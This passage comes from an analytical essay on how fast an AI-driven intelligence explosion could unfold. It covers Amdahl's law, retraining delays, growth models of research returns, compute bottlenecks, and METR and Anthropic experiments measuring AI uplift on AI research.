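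18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months.

After three years, on paper, computers are infinitely fast. (In Solomonoff's version, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents it, the first doubling takes two years and the whole series takes four.)

The argument assumes that every step in making faster computers speeds up along with thought. By the tenth doubling, the AIs would have about a day to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips, and by the twentieth, 90 seconds.

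Suppose instead that 12 of the original 18 months are thinking and 6 are manufacturing, which takes the same time however fast the engineers think. The doublings now take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, so after 36 months the AIs haven't quite finished the third. Progress approaches a finite rate of one doubling every six months, three times the original rate. This version still leaves out that each new generation of hardware has needed more engineers and more money.

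Ord calls the time it takes an AI to help produce its successor the generation time. He proves that improvement can only become infinite by a fixed date, a true singularity, if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Halving the generation time each time is fast enough, but shrinking it to a half, a third, a quarter of the original and so on is too slow, because those fractions add up to infinity. If there is any minimum generation time, a true singularity is impossible, however much each generation improves.

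The minimum time depends on what the AI is improving. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Finding a better way to pre-train a model takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate until the loop ran at machine speed, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

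A minimum generation time would keep AI from becoming literally infinite, but few people who use these models expect that anyway. A minimum of one week would still allow about fifty generations a year. To make a useful estimate of calendar time, we need to know how much of the work is thinking.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the relevant point in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Take a research project that lasts one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that is thinking. If thinking becomes k times faster, it takes p/k. Everything else still takes 1 − p, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/k. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

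S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speed-up if thinking is 50 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 1.6 | about 1.7 |
| 0.9 | about 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 34 | 100 |

The first row is the ten-day research project from before, with thinking in place of coding, and its overall speed-up is already close to the limit. If thinking takes 99% of the time, making it even faster would still increase the overall speed-up a lot. Small changes in p have a large effect at this end of the table, and nobody can measure p that precisely. An overall speed-up of 25, with thinking 50 times faster, requires research to be about 98% thinking.

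Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superintelligence would make algorithms improve 2,000 times faster than people could alone. If it ran the same experiments people do now, everything except thinking would have to take less than 0.05% of the original time, or under four and a half hours a year. These other parts of research take longer than that at every AI company, so a speedup this large would require the AI to change how the research is done.

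Amdahl's law also limits how much an Automated Coder can speed up research. To make research five times faster, an AI has to take over tasks that account for at least 80% of the time, and exactly 80% is enough only if it does those tasks instantly. Earlier work by the *When Decades Become Days* author reported that software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. If that's also true at AI companies, automating only their coding would make research much less than five times faster.

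### What doesn't speed up

For an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person, waiting for a three-month training run is like a person waiting twelve and a half years, and waiting for a 12-hour overnight experiment is like waiting 25 days. The company can give the AI other work in the meantime, but the AI can't use an experiment's result until the experiment has finished. If its next idea depends on that result, thinking faster doesn't let it reach that idea before then.

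A company can run many experiments at the same time if it has enough chips, but buying more chips takes time. AI 2027 forecasts that OpenBrain will use only about 6% of its computing power to run research agents in 2027, because a larger share would give it more researchers than its experiments could keep busy.

Some information comes only from the outside world. Google's Waymo project has been developing self-driving cars for about twenty years, largely by driving them on real roads and fixing what goes wrong. *When Decades Become Days* describes how Waymo rented a parking lot next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco, where the idle cars spent the night honking at each other, a problem evidently no one at Waymo had thought to simulate. An AI engineer doesn't need to drive, but a company that wants a superintelligence to be good at management or medicine may have to test it in real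 offices and hospitals, at the speed those places work.

A lack of good training data can also slow AI progress. AI companies currently improve their data partly by paying human experts to demonstrate good work. An AI that is already better than the experts can't learn much from them, so AI has to produce better training data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. The clearest examples are tasks where a program can check the results.

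People may also insist on checking the AI's work. In *AI 2027*, humans need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day, so if OpenBrain's staff reviewed everything, research would go only as fast as they could review it. The company has an older AI, Agent-2, do some of the supervision, which saves time but leaves people understanding less of the research. A company can skip human review whenever it likes, which it can't do with a training run, but a government can require the review. How much review slows a takeoff therefore depends mostly on how much risk people accept.

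### Does retraining block an explosion?

A company can discover a better algorithm in an afternoon and still need three months to train a model that uses it. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, examines whether this delay would stop progress from accelerating once AI had fully automated the research.

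The note begins with a simple calculation based on Forethought's estimate that software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. That estimate ignores retraining. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally much larger in the most explosive scenarios. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

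Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which the first fully automated AI researcher arrives when training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times faster than it did in 2025. The table shows how many months pass in the model before AI ability becomes infinite, which stands in for whatever limit progress would really hit.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 100 days | Months if the first run takes 30 days |
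|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long, far more than the 20% increase in the simple calculation. The simple calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as AI sped up their research. In the spreadsheet, runs still take one or three months when full automation arrives. So retraining matters most if the super-engineer arrives suddenly.

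The spreadsheet's assumptions bias the result in both directions. The version with retraining devotes half of the computing power to training and half to finding better algorithms, whereas the other version devotes all of it to algorithms, so some of the slowdown comes from having less computing power for research. On the other hand, the spreadsheet assumes the company keeps training the same AI and so keeps the benefit of earlier training, which it would lose if it started from scratch. Forethought also leaves out improvements that would work on an existing model, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run it.

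Forethought concludes that retraining wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but that one is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take three months when it starts. That seems a reasonable reading of a very simple model. This timeline is slower than the one in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder and four months after the superhuman researcher. In that scenario, OpenBrain partly avoids the retraining delay by continuously improving its existing models instead of starting new giant training runs. It is unclear whether a company could reach superintelligence this way, since some improvements only work if a model has them from the start.

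### Better experiments

Applying Amdahl's law here assumes the AI does the same research as before, only with faster thinking. But 1 − p, the share of time spent on things like experiments, depends partly on how well researchers choose which experiments to run. A better researcher might skip nine experiments whose results were predictable and run the tenth at a smaller scale.

We can add this to the formula. If better judgement cuts the time spent on experiments and other waiting by a factor of m, the speed-up becomes

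S = 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k)

With p = 0.4 and thinking 50 times faster, the speed-up is about 1.6. If better judgement also raises m to 10, the speed-up is about 15. Better judgement alone would give only about 2.2, so an AI with both would gain far more than from either alone.

*When Decades Become Days* illustrates how such improvements might combine to produce the enormous speed-ups in the scenario. Suppose an AI picks experiments that are 10 times more informative, learns 5 times more from each one, avoids bugs that would have ruined half of them, and uses 25 times less computing power for each. Multiplying these gives 10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500. The author points out that any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. Multiplying them also assumes that they don't reduce each other's effect, but an experiment that uses 25 times less computing power may well teach the researcher less.

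There is a little evidence about how much AI help could achieve with the same chips. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the scenario's team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AIs helping but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster. Alexander argues that small gains like these would compound, and that making the same researchers think faster must help even when adding more researchers doesn't. But "somewhat faster" is far less than 2,500 times faster, and people are probably bad at imagining what they could do with assistants much better than themselves.

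### Is *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law?

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, written earlier by the same author as *When Decades Become Days*, criticises the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's forecast implies that people working without AI, and with a fixed supply of chips, would need well over a century to reach superintelligence, yet it fits that work into a few years at most. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that this is possible only if AI speeds up practically every part of the research. The work includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and evaluating safety, and some of it will be harder to automate than the rest. If AI couldn't speed up ten minor activities that each take 0.1% of the time, the research as a whole could go at most 100 times faster.

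*AI 2027* had already answered a version of this objection. It described an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law, removing the other half could at most double the speed of research. But if each experiment the AI chose were worth three of the old ones, research would go three times faster even though every experiment took as long as before.

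The critic replied that AI research isn't simply choice multiplied by execution, so excellent choices can't make up for every bottleneck. The critic also thought that choosing experiments well was an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire long after it learned to carry them out. Sherburn's results suggest that AI is already good at designing experiments, which complicates that second point.

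Commenters on the essay pointed out that an AI that is hopeless at some essential part of the job wouldn't yet count as a superhuman AI researcher. The critic changed their mind about the central claim and agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The critic was still unsure how long it would take to build such a system, especially if the job includes more than people usually picture when they hear "AI researcher".

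In a reply that the critic quotes in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecasters says that research taste is the key skill and carries over fairly well between fields, so the exact list of activities matters less than the critic thinks. But the same forecaster excludes data collection from the job, saying it should be treated separately. If collecting data from the outside world is slow, takeoff could be slow too, even if the forecast is right about how fast an AI would do the rest.

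One commenter imagined making a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and running them all a thousand times faster. Assuming that pure mathematics needs no computing power, the commenter expected it to progress more than a thousand times faster, and it's hard to see what would prevent that, because every part of the job is thinking. A superhuman AI researcher could likewise do all the thinking in AI research, but it would still have to run experiments. Once such a system exists, human researchers are no longer the slow part, so the case for a slow takeoff has to rest on how many experiments the system needs, how long they take, and other delays that thinking can't remove.

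## Growth models of AI that improves its own research

When AI does all the research on AI software, each improvement gives the company more research labour for the next one, which is also likely to be harder to find. Progress speeds up if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists already had equations for these two effects in human research, and most numerical estimates of takeoff speed use some version of them.

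### A model with one unknown

Let A be the level of a company's AI software. If A doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers of the same quality on the same chips. Let C be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research that has gone into AI software so far. The simplest model links the two with a single number, r:

A = C^r

If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the software. If r is ½, effort has to quadruple before the software doubles.

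While people do the research, C grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, the AI supplies the effort, so C grows at a rate proportional to A.

Take r = 1.2. To double the software, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. The following doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much new effort as the last one did. But the company now has twice the research labour, so the doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long. For any r, each doubling takes

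2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8. The infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months, roughly nine times the first doubling. At that point A is infinite in the model. The acceleration is gradual at first, since software has to double six times before the pace of progress doubles, and those six doublings take half of the 55 months. Forethought's estimate that the pace would double after about five software doublings corresponds to r = 1.25 in this model.

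With r = 0.8, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2.38 for each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the next two take 7.1 and 8.5 months. Software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The pace stays constant only when r = 1.

Takeoff could be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after full automation a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump before any feedback began. Suppose the jump is tenfold and r is 0.8. The first five doublings would then take a little over four months, compared with thirty months at the old pace. Software would double about 13 times before progress slowed to its old pace. Ord similarly points out that a constant tenfold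 speed-up, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year.

### What replaces infinity

People who use these models usually claim only that the curve fits until growth hits some limit, perhaps after a very large increase in ability. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much.

The distance to the limit matters as much as r, and several things could set that limit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, and couldn't predict chaotic systems. The best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible AI on the same chips. Training data might lack what an AI needs to know about some fields. The first automated researchers might also get stuck. Ord complains that discussions of an intelligence explosion tend to assume it would continue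 to the limits of intelligence itself, when it could stop far earlier.

He also shows that accelerating growth need not reach infinity by a fixed date. In the model above, it does so for any r greater than 1, but that result depends on the particular equation. If each automated researcher's contribution instead rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A × log A. A then eventually outgrows every exponential curve but stays finite at every date. The general test is whether the times needed for each small gain in A, all the way to infinite A, add up to a finite total. If they do, A reaches infinity by a fixed date.

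Ord's theorem about shrinking generation times has a second condition for real feedback loops, which run in discrete steps. It requires that the improvements add up to an infinite total. This is easy to meet, since even gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have an infinite sum. A true singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the loop shortens, which is why retraining delays and other waits matter so much.

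The theorem implies that an explosion would be hard to recognize while it was happening. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would still be finite at every date, even though the first months would look like the start of an explosion. A few years of strong returns also can't show that returns will stay strong, so Ord would count them as only limited evidence for an explosion.

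Some measures can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only rises to 100%. The AI could still be poor at learning from a handful of examples. Ord thinks time horizons, which measure AI by the length of task it can complete, behave somewhat like this, and he warns against using them to track an explosion.

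### Estimating r

No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did the work. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6.

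Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. At the bottom of the widest interval, for reinforcement learning, each doubling would take three times as long as the last, and at the top it would take about two-thirds as long.

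The intervals don't cover every source of error. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread, which biases r if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted. A bigger problem is that computing power was growing very fast in the same years. Some algorithms, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent return on research may have come from the growth in computing power. If so, r would be lower than the historical figure when the stock of chips is fixed.

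Other omissions have the opposite effect and bias the estimates downward. Most estimates cover only pre-training, not later training or the tools around the model. They also treat a better AI as a larger number of equally good researchers, so they may undervalue improvements in quality. Ord argues that models of this sort describe a labour explosion, in which the same intelligence gets cheaper to run, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards these models as roughly a lower bound, since AI could use its effort to become more intelligent instead.

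Another limitation is that the published estimates of r measure how cheaply a company can train a model of a given quality, while running costs determine how many copies it can have. It isn't known whether research yields similar returns on training and running costs. Overall, the estimates make r > 1 little more than a reasonable bet.

### From r to months

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would accelerate if the central estimates held and nothing else got in the way. Their equation is a little richer than A = C^r:

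growth of A per year ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is research labour at a given moment. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. After full automation, E is proportional to A, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for human-led software progress. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times faster than today.

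The λ of 1.40 looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The starting pace matters even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or one doubling every 7.6 months. With that starting pace and λ back at 1.40, the result is about 29 months. An immediate jump in pace at full automation, which Chan and colleagues leave out of the calculation, would shorten all of these figures.

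The size of an intelligence explosion is a separate question from its speed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates what happens after full automation if the stock of chips stays constant. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power, so software would have to improve at twice its recent rate to keep overall progress at its recent pace.

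In the 17-month calculation, software efficiency doubles nine times. At the old pace, those doublings would have taken about 40 months, which is equivalent to 20 months of overall AI progress. So the first 17 months produce only slightly more progress than the old pace would have. The next seven doublings take about six weeks, bringing the total to three years of overall progress and making software 65,000 times more efficient than at the start. Six weeks is half the length of one large training run today, so the equation has probably stopped describing reality by this point.

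Eth and Davidson say the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. Forethought's spreadsheet of retraining delays also gave estimates in months. That timescale is plausible under three conditions, none of which the equations can establish: r is comfortably above 1, the initial jump is large, and software can still improve by several factors of ten.

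### Adding scarce chips

The models so far treat labour as the only input to research. Research also requires computing power for experiments, and a software-driven intelligence explosion is limited to the chips the company already owns.

Economists usually combine two inputs with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. For research labour L and experimental compute K, with equal weights, it is

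research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so extra labour helps less and less, and research effort never rises above a fixed ceiling. The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

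| Elasticity (σ) | Labour doubles | Labour grows 1,000-fold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | about 270 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 1.41 | about 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | about 10 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |

Doubling research labour doesn't double research effort in any of these cases. But I think the real difficulty is that a doubling produces almost the same result whatever σ is, while a thousandfold increase produces very different results depending on σ. Companies have experience of something like the first column, but the argument is about the other two.

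Epoch AI argued that if labour and compute are complements in AI research, any acceleration from software could last only until compute became the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere in the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to an explosion, but replies that the maximum speed-up could still be large. It calculates that with ρ at −0.2, the third row of the table, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster.

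Readers of the essay objected to the formula itself. For an AI company whose only computer was a man with an abacus, the formula with σ at 0.67 implies that giving the same staff unlimited modern chips would speed up their research at most fourfold, which is absurd. Experimental compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, the extra chips should have stopped helping long ago. The essay's author found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against a version that counts only experiments close in size to the leading models.

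The result of the main attempt to measure σ also depends on that distinction. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They find that compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline version, but complements in their "frontier experiments" version, which allows for the growing size of the leading models.

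The two versions measure a company's compute differently. By the baseline measure, these companies came to have vastly more of it. The other version accounts for the growth of training runs, whose compute has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. An experiment of a given size relative to a full training run now needs much more compute, so a company can own many times more chips and still be unable to run many more experiments at close to full scale. Better algorithms don't automatically help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

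Whether σ is above or below 1 therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that people already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, and that more research could improve the methods. But researchers may learn little from small runs about models far larger than any yet built. Data from four companies over eleven years can't settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

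Even the middle case, σ = 1, makes an explosion much harder. When σ is 1 and a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Doubling labour then multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. If duplicated work also reduces λ to 0.7, doubling labour speeds up progress by only 18%.

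With compute fixed, the effective return on labour in this case is a third of r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3, instead of above 1. Ho and Whitfill make a similar adjustment, which cuts returns to about a third and puts them below 1, according to the EA Forum's summary of their article. With returns below 1, a software explosion would not sustain itself, although the initial jump in labour could still produce a burst of progress.

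*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* compares this kind of formula with the economists' older growth model. According to the post, the most important unknown is probably the return on further research at constant compute, which nobody can yet measure and which has no known historical parallel. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu disagree with the AI Futures Project more about this return than about anything else in the model, so their disagreement about takeoff comes largely from different intuitions about its size.

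### When people still do part of the work

Assuming full automation keeps the equations simple, but a company would automate its research gradually. Suppose research consists of 100 essential tasks that take equally long. By Amdahl's law, research goes ten times faster once AI can do 90 of them in almost no time. To double the speed again, AI has to take over five of the remaining ten, because speeding up the first 90 further would save almost no time.

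*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this difference. When technology improves by 1%, AI does η% more research for each unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The model treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. It omits shortages of chips for training and experiments, and covers only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour.

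In the simplest case, no task can substitute for another and AI's own tasks are already abundant, so research effort rises in proportion to 1 divided by the human-only share. Progress then accelerates only if r × μ is greater than 1. If each doubling of software halves the human-only share, μ is 1 and r must exceed 1, the same condition as under full automation, even though people still do some of the work. If each doubling cuts the share by only 30%, μ is about 0.5 and r must exceed 2. If AI gets cheaper without learning any new tasks, μ is zero and the acceleration ends, however large η is.

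Chan and colleagues cite a more optimistic result by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors, who found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome the limits imposed by the tasks that remain. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks would remain. If a super-engineer leaves people to choose the research questions, the model's result depends on how quickly people's share of the work is shrinking.

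Partial automation can also cause a burst of progress that looks like the start of a takeoff but then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI that improves only one of two processes needed to train a model. If each process uses half of the computing power and the AI makes one 100 times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double that performance.

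### Is the loop already strong enough?

Most of this theory concerns a future in which AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback was already strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as one that AI could keep up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

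(algorithms' response to research) × (research's response to better AI) × (AI's response to better algorithms) > 1

The product measures the effect of one pass through the feedback loop. If a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, each pass produces a larger improvement than the one before.

They use a value of 1 for the response of algorithms to research, which corresponds to r with all research inputs counted. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Across existing models, a 1% gain in effective training compute is associated with about 0.065 more ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. On the scale they use, this is an elasticity of 6.5.

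The product therefore exceeds 1 if research's response to better AI is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They then compare this threshold with the gains that staff have reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 works out to about 9% a point over those 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The reported figure is also very likely too high, and it describes people's work, not the output of research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude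 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

The conclusion is sensible, but it rests on an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17 to 19% a point, above the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training at small scale, to tenfold, for all the methods that go into a model. At 2.5-fold, an estimate for pre-training at the scale of the leading models, the threshold rises to about 18%. At tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and the reported gain would already be enough. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns have been rising and that acceleration could become self-sustaining in the near future.

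Their formula may also overstate how much algorithms contribute. If some algorithms work well only in very large training runs, progress with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop, however many new ideas the AI had. Experiments on where past algorithmic gains came from support this worry. The paper counters that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept doing larger ones. An automated researcher with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

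Allowing the stock of chips to grow adds more feedback loops. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, and these improve the AI again. These loops would be slower than the software loop, but they add to it, so the whole system could accelerate even if software alone could not.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that make AI useful across the economy. For AI research to accelerate, only the ability to improve algorithms has to feed back into further improvements. The broader abilities will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them, which might not happen in fields where good training data are scarce. Their model therefore allows for a super-engineer that improves AI research faster and faster while its progress in medicine or management stays slow. They consider this narrow acceleration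 more likely in the near term than a broad one.

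## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had to judge the strength of today's feedback loop partly from what one company's staff said about their own productivity. Experiments can provide better evidence. In these experiments, researchers give an AI research task to an AI system, or to people using one, and compare the results with what people achieve without it.

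In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench, one of the first benchmarks to compare AI agents with human experts on machine-learning engineering. It has seven problems, and a program scores each attempt, so METR could compare agents and experts under the same time limits. The best agents at the time did better than the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts did better when both had much longer. Every problem came with a stated goal and a score, so RE-Bench couldn't show whether an agent would have found a problem worth working on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven later or similar tests with the same limitation.

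Agents have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark that asks them to reproduce research results. Fifteen months later, the best systems had saturated it, meaning they did too well for it to measure further progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR's own expanded set of longer tasks is nearly saturated too. Later that year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

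### People working with AI

RE-Bench tested agents on their own, but in practice people and AI mostly work together. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affected programmers' productivity, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. Together they listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one, so the trial compared the same people's work with and without AI. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

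The jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

These programmers were unusually hard to help because they had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other programmers or to later AI. The sample was also small. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat could have found anything from jobs taking 55% less time to jobs taking 193% more. The gap between what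 the programmers believed and what happened is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason to be careful with the productivity gains that staff at AI companies report.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

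The trial also lost many of the cases in which AI helped most. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

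Timing the work had also become difficult, because some programmers started an agent on one job and did something else while it ran, which made it unclear how many hours to count for each job. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up these programmers by early 2026, and by more than the raw figures suggest, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much.

A study can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times faster. No one had to work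 without AI, so METR avoided the refusals that had spoiled the earlier trial. But the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI would have been, and it used only one script.

### When a program keeps the score

Anthropic sets its models a similar task without a human partner. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. By Anthropic's estimate, a skilled person can make it about 4 times faster in four to eight hours.

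*The Research Loop*, an article about the result, says the task involves original research. That seems overstated, since Anthropic supplies both the goal and the test. The 52-fold speedup also depended on slow starting code, which ran at no more than about 2% of the speed it could have reached. A company's main training code is presumably much closer to its limit. The improvement from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in eleven months is strong evidence that models have become much better at this kind of engineering, but Anthropic's own training runs probably won't speed up by nearly as much.

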